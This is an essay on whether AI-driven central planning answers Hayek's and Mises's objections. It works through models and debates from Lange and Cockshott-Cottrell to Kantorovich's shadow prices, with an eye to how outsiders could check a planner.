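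Some followers of Mises think the discussion of knowledge is a distraction. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous argues that planners lack property rights and that no amount of data can make up for this. On his account, Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people because everyone involved owns something and can lose it, while a minister in tiny socialist Estonia could not plan at all. This partly repeats the earlier point that losses take resources away from whoever made the mistake, and AI does not resolve it.

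### A model of headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the best-developed case that AI favours central control. Their model describes an organisation with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafes. The parties first agree on who will own the premises and equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as the months a cafe manager might spend learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the resulting income according to the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution to the groups it could have joined.

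A manager who owns her cafe could still earn something on her own if she fell out with headquarters. Ownership therefore increases what she gains from learning about the neighbourhood, so she learns more about it.

The model first assumes, in line with Hayek, that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that the cafe is useless without it. Moving ownership from her to headquarters then gives her less reason to make an effort and headquarters no more reason than before, so local ownership produces more in total. AI reverses this result if it turns her knowledge into something that headquarters can own along with the ovens.

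Even then, headquarters may not be able to handle every cafe. The general version of the model has four quantities:

- N is the number of managers, each with one cafe and the knowledge that goes with it.
- K is the number of cafes whose information headquarters can process.
- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. If λ is 1.3, directing the cafes together raises the return on a party's effort by 30%. It is never below 1.
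- α (alpha) is local autonomy, the fraction of the return on her effort that a manager could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With eleven cafes and an α of 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 12/10, or 1.6. If headquarters can process only two cafes, N/K is 5.5 and the threshold is 8.8, so coordination would have to make effort almost nine times as productive. If headquarters can process all eleven, N/K is 1 and the threshold falls to 1.6.

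The formula comes from adding up the managers' incentives. Let 1 stand for the return on a manager's effort when she works with headquarters on her own cafe alone. With eleven managers, the rule for dividing income gives that return a weight of 5/12, and it gives a weight of 1/2 to whatever she could earn by herself. A manager who owns her cafe therefore has an incentive of 5/12 + 1/2 × 0.5, which is 2/3, and all eleven together have 22/3. Under central ownership she has nothing to fall back on, but coordination multiplies the other part by λ if headquarters processes her cafe. With two such cafes the total is 10/12 × λ, which passes 22/3 when λ is above 8.8. (The full model also has a term for everyone working together, but it is the same under both arrangements and drops out.)

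The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be better when λ is below the threshold. The model assumes that λ stays the same however many cafes headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. They don't estimate λ for any real organisation. An AI that raises K makes central control more likely to be better, but nobody can tell from the formula whether it would be better for a whole economy.

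Their evidence comes from companies. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to head office by satellite from 1987 and took decisions about stock away from store managers. These cases show that a distant office with good data can replace a lot of local judgement. But both companies bought supplies and sold goods at market prices, and both relied on data about what paying customers did. Ova likewise describes Walmart's interior as a plan and says that "what disciplines Walmart is the exterior price".

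Nobody in the model checks headquarters. The only other parties are the managers, and there are no customers, lenders, competitors or regulators. Headquarters also can't misuse a cafe. When K is low, it fails to coordinate some cafes, but every cafe it does process gains λ. The closest thing to a check is α, because a manager who could leave with her cafe has some power to object. Central ownership removes that power, and the only effect in the model is that she has less incentive to work hard.

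Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss accountability separately from their mathematics. They write that the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on "how power is made accountable", and they mention citizens' assemblies and data trusts without endorsing either. They also expect some laws to continue to require human oversight and auditable records, which could keep certain decisions local even where central control would be cheaper.

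### AI could also favour smaller organisations

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, Goldfarb argues that the same mechanism can also favor decentralization. In a cafe franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is held by headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers local routines. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, a franchisee could acquire what headquarters knows and leave the franchise. Goldfarb cites a 2025 field experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, unless a few developers keep control of it.

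Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed for this possibility but thought the gains from coordination would usually outweigh it. Goldfarb doubts that a model of a firm supports large conclusions about Hayek or socialism. He says that if it does, it could equally support a new era of small-scale capitalism. If he is right, AI does not make planning inevitable, and an economy that kept its markets would keep their prices. His argument is less useful to a country that has already chosen an AI planner, except that its journalists and auditors might have capable AI systems too.

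In his 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu worried mainly about power. He called AI doing all the work of a market "a very big if", but argued that even if it succeeded, a central authority would still control everything. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, Acemoglu writes, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data would have made the seizures more thorough. Ukraine had no one who could find out what the authorities were doing and make them stop. Lavoie had a similar worry in the 1980s, and the foreword to the Mercatus Center's *National Economic Planning* lists the concentration of power as the first of two defects he found in planning.

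Acemoglu wanted more regulation of the companies that develop AI, because they also centralise information and he could imagine a large share of humanity relying on one model. People do not usually draw that lesson from Hayek, but Acemoglu did not conclude that markets are safe in the age of AI.

### Sandbu, Pirrong and the missing trades

In the August 2026 column that restarted the debate, Sandbu asked readers to imagine an AI with all the data that people's devices record about their transactions. He wrote that such a system "would surely bury Hayek", because it could predict who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise".

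Market prices weight people's wants by their wealth, while an AI system with records on each household could give a hungry family's needs more weight than the family's income would give them in a market.

Pirrong thought the idea laughable because even an enormous data set holds only a small part of what people use when they decide. He argued that an AI might predict which car he would buy but would be much worse at predicting how he weighs leisure against income, which is private and can change from one day to the next. On the supply side, machines break, and workers find better ways to use them without writing anything down. These objections repeat the claims about dispersed and tacit knowledge, and are weak for the same reason, because AI keeps getting better at handling both.

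His most original objection is that Sandbu's AI learns from transactions, but "if AI is making resource allocation decisions, those transactions will never occur". The planner would start with a large archive of market behaviour and add nothing to it, so the archive would go out of date as tastes, products and technology changed.

Ova reached the same conclusion in a paper also dated August 2026. He argues that a planning model trains on choices people made with limited budgets, so abolishing prices "switches off the process that generates the model's own inputs". He calls this an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of getting people to reveal their preferences that works without binding budgets would refute it. He thinks finding one would be the most important discovery supporters of planning could make.

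Pirrong's wording is too strong in one respect. People in a planned economy would still eat, travel, complain and throw things away, and the planner could observe all of it. If a household finishes its bread every week and leaves half its milk, the planner can safely send less milk. But the planner can't see what the household would give up to get something else, because nobody has asked the household to give anything up. For example, the planner doesn't know whether the household would trade its spare milk for a bus ticket.

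### Asking people, offering choices and running trials

Ova explains why a questionnaire, the simplest replacement for the missing trades, would probably fail. Suppose a planner asks a hundred clinics how many beds they need and shares out beds according to the answers. A clinic loses nothing by exaggerating and may get more beds, so each one exaggerates. The planner learns to discount the answers, the clinics exaggerate further, and eventually the planner can learn little about need from them. The planner could restrain the clinics by charging for each bed they request, but it would then be using prices.

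He supports this with two theorems. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the simpler one in 1983 for a single buyer and a single seller, each of whom privately knows what the good is worth to them. No trading rule can get both to report their values honestly, leave them free to walk away, work without an outside subsidy, and ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. This limit applies to markets as well as planning, so the theorem can't show that private information would cause greater losses under planning.

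Audits are another way to keep people honest. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a simulation study from June 2026, simulates an audit of 1,500 needs that people either report truthfully or inflate by between 15% and 140%. Anyone whose report is too far from an independent estimate of the need loses part of the allocation. The audit caught 91.5% of the lies, and on average lying left people worse off. The author, Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, warns against making much of this, because the penalties grow steeply by design and everybody in the test lies at once, so it does not show what a lone liar would gain. The audit also treats its own estimate as the true need, and a planner with an estimate that accurate would have little need for people's reports.

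Offering people choices looks more promising. A planner could give every household 100 points a month to spend on extra heating at 20 points a week or restaurant meals at 10 points each. A household that takes two weeks of heating gives up four meals, so its decision reveals a real sacrifice. The planner gets new data each month about current goods and tastes, so Pirrong's objection no longer applies to that part of the economy. But this doesn't answer Ova's challenge, because the points are a binding budget. He would say the planner has kept a form of the price mechanism, and he explicitly allows for socialist economies that do so. Much of the disagreement about consumer goods is therefore about what to call such a system.

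The planner learns much less from the points about machines and materials. A household that spends points on heating gives up something else it wanted for itself, while a factory manager who spends them on steel is using an allowance that came with her job. Her choices show what steel is worth only if someone can tell when she wastes it and reduces her allowance when she does.

Experiments would help with production. An AI planner could install a new type of oven in fifty bakeries chosen at random and compare them with fifty others. It would learn how much flour, fuel and labour each type used per loaf, possibly more reliably than a market would, since firms rarely test anything so carefully. But if the new oven saved labour and used more fuel, the planner would have to decide how much fuel an hour of labour is worth. The trial alone does not solve that problem, which Mises raised with his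 railway example.

APG accepts that AI can experiment but asks who would decide which ideas to test, fund further or drop. In a market, an inventor rejected by one investor can try others and needs to persuade only one. Under a single planner, a refusal is final unless the planner deliberately supports some proposals it expects to fail. A well-designed planner might do that, but it would still decide how much to spend on ideas it disagreed with, and nobody else would have the resources to show that the amount was too small.

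The objection that planning ends its own data supply is right about one source of data, but other sources could replace it. A planner that combined these methods might know enough to run an economy tolerably well. An overseer would be in a worse position, because the planner would write the questions, set the terms of the choices, select the trials and hold the results. Households make their own choices between heating and meals, and those choices would count as oversight information if somebody outside the planner collected and published them. The bakery trials would count only if outsiders could inspect the ovens or repeat the experiment.

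### A simulated contest between planner and market

Fernández Salguero tries to compare planning and markets directly in a simulation. The simulation generates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and each system has to supply the population. He scores the results using a loss with eleven parts, including unmet need, inequality, corruption, pollution and administrative cost. A lower loss is better, and he repeats the scoring with 25 different sets of weights.

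The planner in this contest solves equations and does not learn. It calculates total production from an estimate of demand that is off by about 3% on average and a table of how much each sector uses of every sector's output. If growing a tonne of wheat takes 0.2 tonnes of wheat as seed, supplying 8 tonnes to the public means growing 10. In the market, which runs for ten rounds, firms expand or contract according to their profit margins, and prices rise with shortages and fall with surpluses. A third system, the "meta-market", is a market with smoother prices and larger emergency supplies.

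| Economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five holdout economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The author set aside the holdout economies for the final test. The planner had the lowest loss in all fifteen, under every set of weights, and in a hundred more economies that he generated as a check. He also used a program to search for conditions in which the planner would lose to the meta-market, and it found none.

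Fernández Salguero then spends much of the paper explaining why this is not evidence for planning. The simulation places its 140 firms at random among 150 sectors, and in a typical simulated economy 61 sectors (40.7%) had no firm. No firm can move into an empty sector, however high the price there goes, so those sectors rely on small automatic supplies. The planner, by contrast, sets a production target for every sector.

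The scoring favours the planner too. It compares the planner's total output with what the public wants, even though some of that output goes back into production. If the wheat harvest were only 8 tonnes, 1.6 tonnes would go for seed and 6.4 would reach the public, yet the simulation would record no shortage. The planner also has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand where capacity allows, and the market has no comparable emergency scheme. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential needs unmet and the market left 78%, a difference mostly due to that rule.

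The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does, so the search for conditions that would defeat the planner could never have found an abuse. Four of the five types of holdout economy also appear among the training economies, which makes them a weaker test than the term "holdout" implies.

The most serious problem for the question of knowledge is that the simulation starts the planner with the full table of production, every sector's capacity and a slightly blurred version of local information that is supposed to be hidden. The author says this amounts to "aggregating the very knowledge that the Hayekian critique treats as difficult to centralize". He proposes a fairer contest in which households know their own needs, firms know their own methods and suppliers, and the planner has only reports, audits and figures that arrive late. Firms would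 have to buy their inputs and could enter new sectors at a cost, and the planner would have to spend time and resources to build new capacity.

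## Planning with prices adjusted by trial and error

Lange's answer to Mises keeps prices but has a planning board set them, where trades between private owners used to form them. An overseer still has reason not to dismiss these prices as the planner's own work, because anyone can compare them with what is on the shelves, and the board can't restock an empty shelf by announcing a different price.

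### Lange's model, step by step

Abba Lerner helped develop this model, and the economist David Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, calls it the most interesting reply from the socialist side. Households spend their income on whatever goods they like and choose their jobs freely. The state owns the factories, though Lange would have let small private firms remain. Ordinary bargaining and buying set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The board publishes a list of prices for everything else used in production.

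Managers must treat the listed prices as fixed and follow two rules. They choose the mix of inputs with the lowest average cost, and they expand output until marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more unit, equals the price. If a cement works spends $5,000 a day to make 100 tonnes and would spend $5,060 to make 101, the marginal cost is $60. With cement at $70, the extra tonne is worth more than the inputs it uses, so the manager makes it. Further tonnes need overtime and an older kiln, and the manager stops when the next one would cost more than $70. A private firm under perfect competition would do the same to maximize its profit, so the rule reproduces that behaviour without a private owner. The directors of each industry apply a similar test when they decide whether to build new plants.

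After each accounting period, the board checks stocks. It raises the prices of goods that have run short and lowers the prices of goods that have piled up. It sets the interest rate in the same way, so that the amount of capital managers ask for matches the amount available. How much the country saves in total is a political decision.

Lange seems to have thought these rules applied to any efficient economy. The economist Tadeusz Kowalik (2018) notes that the textbook Lange began to outline in 1945 had a chapter on the ideal allocation of resources but none on socialism. No country has run the model, not even Lange's own Poland, so the arguments for and against it depend on its logic.

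### Finding the right price, or missing it

Suppose buyers want 120 − 2p units of a good at a price of p. The first unit costs 1 to make, the second costs 2, and so on, so managers who follow the marginal-cost rule make p units. At a price of 40, buyers want 40 units and managers make 40. The board doesn't know either formula. It starts at a price of 30, where buyers want 60 units and managers make 30, and sees a shortage of 30. It then raises the price by a fixed fraction of any shortage or lowers it by the same fraction of any surplus.

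| Round | Price, using 0.2 | Imbalance | Price, using 0.7 | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 short | 30 | 30 short |
| 2 | 36 | 12 short | 51 | 33 surplus |
| 3 | 38.4 | 4.8 short | 27.9 | 36.3 short |
| 4 | 39.36 | 1.92 short | 53.31 | 39.93 surplus |

With a fraction of 0.2, the price settles towards 40, but with 0.7 it overshoots by more each time. Each increase of 1 in the price cuts demand by two units and adds one unit of supply, so the shortage or surplus is always three times the price's distance from 40. A fraction of 0.2 therefore moves the price 0.6 of the way to 40, while a fraction of 0.7 moves it 2.1 times the distance, so it ends up on the other side of 40 and 10% further away.

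In this example, any fraction below two thirds eventually works, and one third works in a single move. For a good whose buyers and makers respond more strongly to price, even 0.2 could be too large. The board therefore needs some idea of these responses to choose the fraction well, although the procedure was supposed to work without that knowledge. Lange later admitted that he had simply assumed prices would settle.

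An outside overseer could check whether the board is following its own rule, because stocks, queues and price changes are visible at every step. If the board held the price at 30 while shops turned customers away, it would be breaking the rule. Soviet administered prices could not be checked this way, because nobody had promised to change them when queues formed. The overseer could also see whether the rule works, since anyone who shops would notice a price that went from 30 to 51 and then down to 27.9.

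Other errors don't show up in the stocks. Suppose the manager responds to the shortage at a price of 30 by making the product worse, so that buyers want only 90 − 2p units. At that price they want 30 units, which is exactly what the factory makes. The queue disappears, and the board sees no reason to change anything. The board also can't detect demand for products that nobody has tried to make, because they have no stock to run down.

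Managers' true costs are the hardest to see. Suppose a manager runs the plant carelessly, or exaggerates his costs, so that each unit appears to cost twice what it should. He then makes p/2 units at price p, and trial and error settles on a price of 48 and an output of 24. There is no shortage or surplus, yet people get 24 units when they could have had 40. The planner can tell from balanced stocks that the price fits the manager's behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is wasteful.

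### Lange turns to the computer

In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange said that answering Hayek would now be much simpler. "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer", he wrote, as quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, and the solution will appear "in less than a second". These equations set each good's supply equal to its demand. Lange thought the market solved them slowly, with swings that might never settle, and that each price change brought gains and losses to different groups. He thought a computer could search for the solution without affecting anyone in the process.

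He wanted to keep shops because computers had limited capacity, socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets, and he expected the market's actual operation to confirm what the computer forecast. He trusted current prices least as a guide to long-term investment, because building an industry changes the conditions those prices reflect. For such investment, he wanted to use shadow prices computed from the plan.

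Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, made a similar prediction for the age of AI. On the same blog, he is quoted as saying that with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market", and he expects planning to grow over three decades. Boettke and Candela, who quote him, group this with Lange's proposal, which they think assumes away Hayek's knowledge problem. Somebody must write the equations correctly before Lange's computer can solve them in a second.

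Moving the search into a computer also changes what outsiders see. When a board tries a price of 30 in real shops, customers find empty shelves. A computer can try 30, 36 and 38.4 internally and announce only 40. This avoids queues if the computer's estimate of demand is right, but if the estimate is wrong, the first public sign comes when shoppers respond to the announced price. Confirmation by real buyers, which Lange kept, therefore matters most to overseers. An AI planner could keep this check by computing a first price and then correcting it against actual stocks, provided that people outside the planner could count them.

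### Hayek's first objection: slow prices

Hayek replied in 1940 to Lange and to another economist, H. D. Dickinson, who had proposed much the same system, and reprinted the reply in *Individualism and Economic Order* (Hayek 1948). He accepted that trial and error could approach the right prices if conditions stayed the same. But conditions change every day, so he thought the practical question was which method adjusts faster. Under Lange's method, someone must report a shortage, officials must check the report and clear up contradictions, and managers must receive the new price list. Hayek compared this to an army in which every man moves only on a special command and exactly as far as headquarters orders. He also complained that neither writer had said how long a price would stay in force.

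In the earlier example, delay in adjusting the price makes shortages larger when demand keeps growing. If demand grows by 6 units every month, the right price rises by 2 a month. A board that reviews the price monthly, using the fraction 0.2, ends up with a price about 3.3 below the right one and a permanent shortage of 10 units. If it reviews the price daily, and buyers and managers respond within the day, the shortage shrinks to about a third of a unit.

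Software that reads tills and stock records can easily change prices that often, so AI removes most of this objection. But it doesn't make factories faster. If a plant needs a month to increase output, a board that raises the price every day will keep reacting to a shortage the plant is already fixing, and the price may overshoot as it did with the fraction 0.7.

Hayek also asked what managers should do when they can see a price change coming. Lange wanted them to treat prices as constant, which Hayek thought absurd if they knew prices would change. If the board publishes its pricing rule, anyone who sees a price of 30 and a shortage of 30 can predict that the next price will be 36. A manager who uses the good then has reason to order extra now, which makes the shortage look larger than it is. AI could make this problem worse, because every manager's software can forecast the board's next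 move. Smaller and more frequent price changes would at least reduce the benefit of ordering early.

### Ships, buildings and other single orders

A planning board can set a price for standard cement and watch whether stocks rise or fall. But Hayek pointed out that much of heavy industry makes goods to individual order. These industries rarely make the same ship, building or special machine twice in a short time, and the firms able to make it differ from one order to the next. The board would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer before fixing a price. Hayek expected this to become either "the cause of infinite delay or a pure formality".

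An AI system could read the drawings for a ferry, compare them with past jobs and estimate a cost in minutes, which would deal with the delay. But trial and error needs repeated trials, and a one-off ferry has no stock that could run down or pile up to show that its price was wrong. If the system estimates $40 million and the shipyard spends $52 million, an overseer can't tell from this one case whether the estimate was too low or the yard was wasteful. Bids of $50 million, $51 million and $54 million from three rival yards would help, because each yard would lose its own money by bidding too little. A board could also ask state shipyards for bids, but their managers would have less reason to be careful.

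Computers have weakened a related objection from Hayek, who thought the board would have to set a single price for a whole class of goods, whatever the place, time or quality, because separate prices would be almost infinite in number. A local shortage then could not affect the price until officials acted, and nobody would ever profit from incurring extra costs to relieve it quickly. Computers can store and update a separate price for every town and hour, as American electricity operators already do. Differences in quality remain difficult to price if the only people who measure quality are the managers whose work it reflects.

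### Judging a manager's decisions

Lange's board would have to check whether a factory could have spent less, as well as whether it spent what it reported, which is what an ordinary auditor checks. That means judging what the manager "might have done and ought to have done", in Hayek's words. Hayek predicted that managers would care more about being able to justify a decision than about being right. Dickinson wanted to give managers bonuses, and to treat losses as a sign of failure even though profits were not always a sign of success. Hayek thought this would make managers afraid of any risk that somebody else would judge afterwards.

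AI helps more here than with single orders. It could record what the manager knew on the day of the decision, so that nobody judges him by later events. It could also compare similar plants. If thirty-nine cement works burn about 110 kilograms of fuel per tonne and a fortieth burns 140 in the same kind of kiln, an inspector would know to start with the fortieth. An overseer with access to the records could make the same comparison.

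Comparing plants is only a useful check if several of them make their own decisions. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes a 1934 version of Lange's socialism in which each industry was a monopoly, and Hayek suspected that Lange's later model still relied on national trusts. If one trust makes all the cement, its critics have nothing to compare it with. Forty plants that all follow the same AI system present a similar problem, because they may all make the same mistake, and then none would stand out.

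AI helps less with deciding who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a manager buys 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the board then cuts the price by $50 a tonne. The $50,000 loss may be due to the manager's bad timing or the board's bad pricing. Responsibility is even harder to assign for new investment, because an official also has to approve the manager's plan. Hayek concluded that it would be "impossible to assess the responsibility for mistakes". If one AI planner sets the price, approves the purchase and audits the result, it is clearly the one responsible, but it is hard to find anyone else with the evidence to prove the mistake.

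Hayek was willing to assume that socialist managers would be as able and as keen to save money as private ones, but he worried about the absence of newcomers. He argued that the cheapest way to make something has to be discovered, often by someone other than the person running the existing plant. In a market, the discoverer can open a rival plant and charge less. In the earlier example, a newcomer with normal costs would undercut the careless manager who sells at 48, and the fall in price would expose the waste. Under Lange's board, the newcomer must first persuade the authority that he can do better. AI could examine thousands of such proposals, but its refusals would be final, as they would be for inventors.

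Lange may have seen the strength of this point. *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism* quotes him as saying that a private sector gives the whole economy "a pliability and flexibility" that only private initiative can provide. Even small private firms would help overseers, because their costs would provide a comparison that no board had arranged.

### Planning in hours of labour

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell designed a system that, unlike Lange's, has no prices for machines and materials. A central computer works out the labour time in every product, counting both the work done on it and the work that went into its inputs. If a chair takes 5 hours to assemble and uses two panels that take 1.5 hours each, its labour value is 8 hours.

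Written as an equation, the labour value of good i is

vᵢ = λᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ,

where λᵢ is the direct labour in one unit and aᵢⱼ is the amount of good j that the unit uses up. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that for an economy with ten million products, standard methods would take a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Most products use perhaps a hundred inputs, however, and a program that ignores the rest and accepts a close approximation would need about 17 minutes.

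People earn labour tokens for their hours at work, after a deduction for public services and investment. They can spend tokens only on consumer goods, and each token is cancelled once spent. Every item is marked with its labour value, but a marketing authority raises or lowers the price until demand matches supply. If the 8-hour chair sells for 12 tokens, people are willing to give up 12 hours of work for something that takes 8. The ratio of price to labour value is 1.5, so planners should order more chairs. As more arrive, the price should fall towards 8. If the chair sold for only 6 tokens, they should order fewer. The exact rule compares each ratio with the average for all consumer goods, which should be close to 1. The computer then calculates which inputs the new plan needs and assigns them to the factories.

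Overseers get information here that most markets don't provide. A shopper can read both numbers, and a journalist can check a year later whether planners made more of the goods with high ratios. Cockshott and Cottrell would also abolish commercial secrecy, because the planning computers need data on how each plant makes its products. If outsiders could read the same records, they could recalculate the 8-hour figure themselves. A plant that exaggerated its inputs would raise its product's labour value and so lower its own ratio, which gives it some reason to report them honestly.

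A critic, Brewster, objected that this isn't really socialist calculation, because the labour values depend on a market for consumer goods. Cockshott (2009), in *Notes for a critique of Brewster*, replied that Lange and Dickinson had allowed such a market too. For oversight, the dependence is an advantage, because without shoppers' choices every number in the system would come from the plan or the plants.

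Those choices give planners little information about scarce materials. In Mises's example, two goods each take ten hours of labour, but one uses twice as much of a raw material. Measured by labour time, they have the same value, even if the material is running out. Cockshott and Cottrell answer that markets also let people use up such resources too cheaply, and they would rather settle the matter by public debate. Even in a good debate, participants would have no price to help them judge how many hours of work are worth spending to save a tonne of copper.

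### Machines, materials and whole factories

Neither design has independent prices for capital goods, the machines, buildings and equipment used to make other things. Lange's board publishes prices for standard machines, and stock levels can show when those prices are badly wrong. But the board has a large say in how much money managers have to spend. If it gives arms factories generous funds, they will order more lathes, and the price of lathes will rise. An overseer might take the higher price as evidence that lathes had become more useful, when it partly reflects the board's own funding decision.

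Capital goods have no price in this scheme, so they need another test. Cockshott and Cottrell propose averaging the difference between price and labour value across all the consumer goods made with a particular machine. Suppose this difference typically varies by 2 hours from one good to another, and the machine helps to make 25 goods. If only chance were at work, the average should fall within about 0.8 hours of zero in 95% of cases (twice 2, divided by the square root of 25). An average of −1.2 hours would be a reason to investigate.

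The test is ingenious, and an AI system could run it on every input each day, but it works badly where Mises expected the most trouble. For a machine used in only three goods, the margin widens to 2.3 hours, which could hide a lot of waste. Steel and electricity have the opposite problem because they go into almost everything. A wasteful steel industry would raise the labour values of thousands of products together, but it could still pass the test because the average for all consumer goods should be zero by design. Cockshott and Cottrell would also compare plants that make the same thing, which might catch one wasteful steelworks but not a wasteful method that all steelworks use.

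| Evidence for overseers | Lange's model | Cockshott and Cottrell's design |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' response to prices | Kept | Kept, with labour values beside the prices |
| Wages that respond to demand for workers | Kept | Mostly dropped |
| Prices of machines and materials | Set by the board and tested against stocks | Dropped, with labour values instead |
| Sale prices of factories and firms | Dropped | Dropped |
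| Newcomers who undercut existing producers | Dropped in state industries | Dropped |

The missing sale prices matter most in deciding who should run a factory. Hayek asked how the board would choose between leaving a plant with its present manager, at the value he put on it, and giving it to another who promised a higher return. In a market, the second manager would have to find the money to buy the plant, and both he and his lenders would lose if the returns fell short. Lange's board would have two forecasts from people with none of their own money at stake. An AI planner might well judge those forecasts better than the board could, but a citizen who suspected a wrong choice would have no rival offer to cite as evidence.

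## Prices computed from a plan, and what they prove

Lange's board finds its prices by watching shops and warehouses. A planner that calculates the best plan directly gets a different set of prices, called shadow prices, as a by-product. Each scarce resource has one, including the machines and materials that Mises thought nobody could value without a market. Shadow prices are the strongest reply to premise 3 because an outsider can use them to check part of the planner's work by hand.

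### Kantorovich's plywood problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered these prices while working on a problem from industry. In 1937 the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. Each machine peeled each kind at a different speed, and the trust wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. His 1939 paper, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (published in English as Kantorovich 1960), showed that cutting timber, allotting fuel to boilers and dividing farmland among crops led to the same kind of problem. In one small example, reassigning work among seven machines raised output from 77 complete sets of parts to 86 at no extra cost. Mathematicians now call the subject linear programming, the study of how to make a total as large as possible when the total and all the limits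 on it are simple sums.

Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the idea with two machines that peel two kinds of wood, called pine and birch here for clarity. In a given time, the slow machine can peel 10 units of either wood, and the fast machine can peel 20 units of pine or 40 of birch. The plan calls for equal amounts of each wood. Suppose the manager counts a unit of pine as worth 2 and a unit of birch as worth 1. The slow machine then produces more value by peeling pine, while the fast machine produces a value of 40 with either wood, so the manager can divide its time to equalize the totals. If it spends half its time on each wood, it peels 10 units of pine and 20 of birch. Together with the slow machine's 10 units of pine, that makes 20 units of each wood, the most the two machines can produce in equal amounts.

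The 2 to 1 ratio came from the machines' speeds and the required proportions, without any trade in wood. Kantorovich found such ratios by guessing prices, assigning each machine the work that was worth most at those prices, and raising the price of whatever ran short. The Plywood Trust's problem took seven rounds. This is close to Lange's procedure, carried out on paper instead of in shops.

Gardner wrote that Kantorovich's fundamental insight was that "an optimal plan is inseparable from its prices". Even a plan written entirely in quantities implies a set of prices if it is the best plan available. According to *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024), Kantorovich considered this insight his major contribution to economics. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) explains that he called these prices "objectively determined valuations" because the word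 "prices" would have invited ideological attack, and Marxists could not argue against the word "objectively".

His valuations put a figure on land, water and forests, which Soviet planners had treated as free. He wrote to Gosplan, the state planning agency, to suggest reforming the prices it used, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary.

### Checking a plan with two prices

Suppose a planner has 100 machine hours and 160 tonnes of steel, and can make two products. A unit of X takes 1 hour and 2 tonnes and is worth 3. A unit of Y takes 1 hour and 1 tonne and is worth 2. If x and y are the quantities, the planner has to

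maximize 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 (machine hours) and 2x + y ≤ 160 (steel),

with neither quantity below zero. The answer is x = 60 and y = 40, which uses up both resources and has a value of 260.

With one more machine hour, the best plan would be 59 of X and 42 of Y, worth 261, so the shadow price of an hour is 1. With one more tonne of steel, it would be 61 of X and 39 of Y, also worth 261, so the shadow price of steel is 1 too. These prices hold only within limits. If the planner had more than 160 hours, only steel would limit production, and another hour would add nothing.

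An outsider who doubts that 260 is the maximum could try other plans, but she would never know whether she had missed a better one. The shadow prices save her the search. At a price of 1 for each resource, the inputs to a unit of X cost 3 and the inputs to a unit of Y cost 2, exactly what the products are worth. So no plan can be worth more than the resources it uses, and all the resources together are worth 100 + 160. In one line,

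3x + 2y = (x + y) + (2x + y) ≤ 100 + 160 = 260.

She has now ruled out every better plan without seeing the planner's software. This matters for AI because a planner could find its answer by a method nobody understands and still give people a proof they can follow. Mathematicians showed in 1951 that every linear problem with a best plan has prices that prove the plan is best. Gardner notes that this result, the duality theorem, was not Kantorovich's, since he had stopped working on economics in 1943, when it became dangerous.

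A bad plan fails the test. Suppose the planner puts all the steel into X, makes 80 units worth 240, and leaves 20 machine hours idle. To show that 240 is the maximum, it needs prices at which the resources are worth 240 in total and neither product is worth more than its inputs. Pricing steel at 1.5 and machine hours at zero gives the right total. But Y's inputs then cost 1.5 and Y is worth 2, so the outsider can ask why the planner isn't making any Y. No other prices would work, because if each product's inputs cost at least as much as the product is worth, the resources are worth at least 260 in total.

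Shadow prices also help outsiders argue for something new. Suppose an engineer proposes a product worth 4 that takes 2 hours and 1 tonne of steel. Its inputs cost 3 at the published prices, so making a little of it would improve the plan, and the planner would have to explain a refusal. Hayek worried that newcomers would have to persuade the authority, but with published shadow prices they would at least have figures to support their case.

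Some plans have more than one valid set of prices. If the plywood plan had called for one unit of pine to every four of birch, the best output would have been 10 units of pine and 40 of birch, and any price ratio between 1 and 2 would have supported it. A journalist who saw the ratio move from 1.2 to 1.8 might conclude that pine had become scarcer, when the planner had only switched to another valid ratio.

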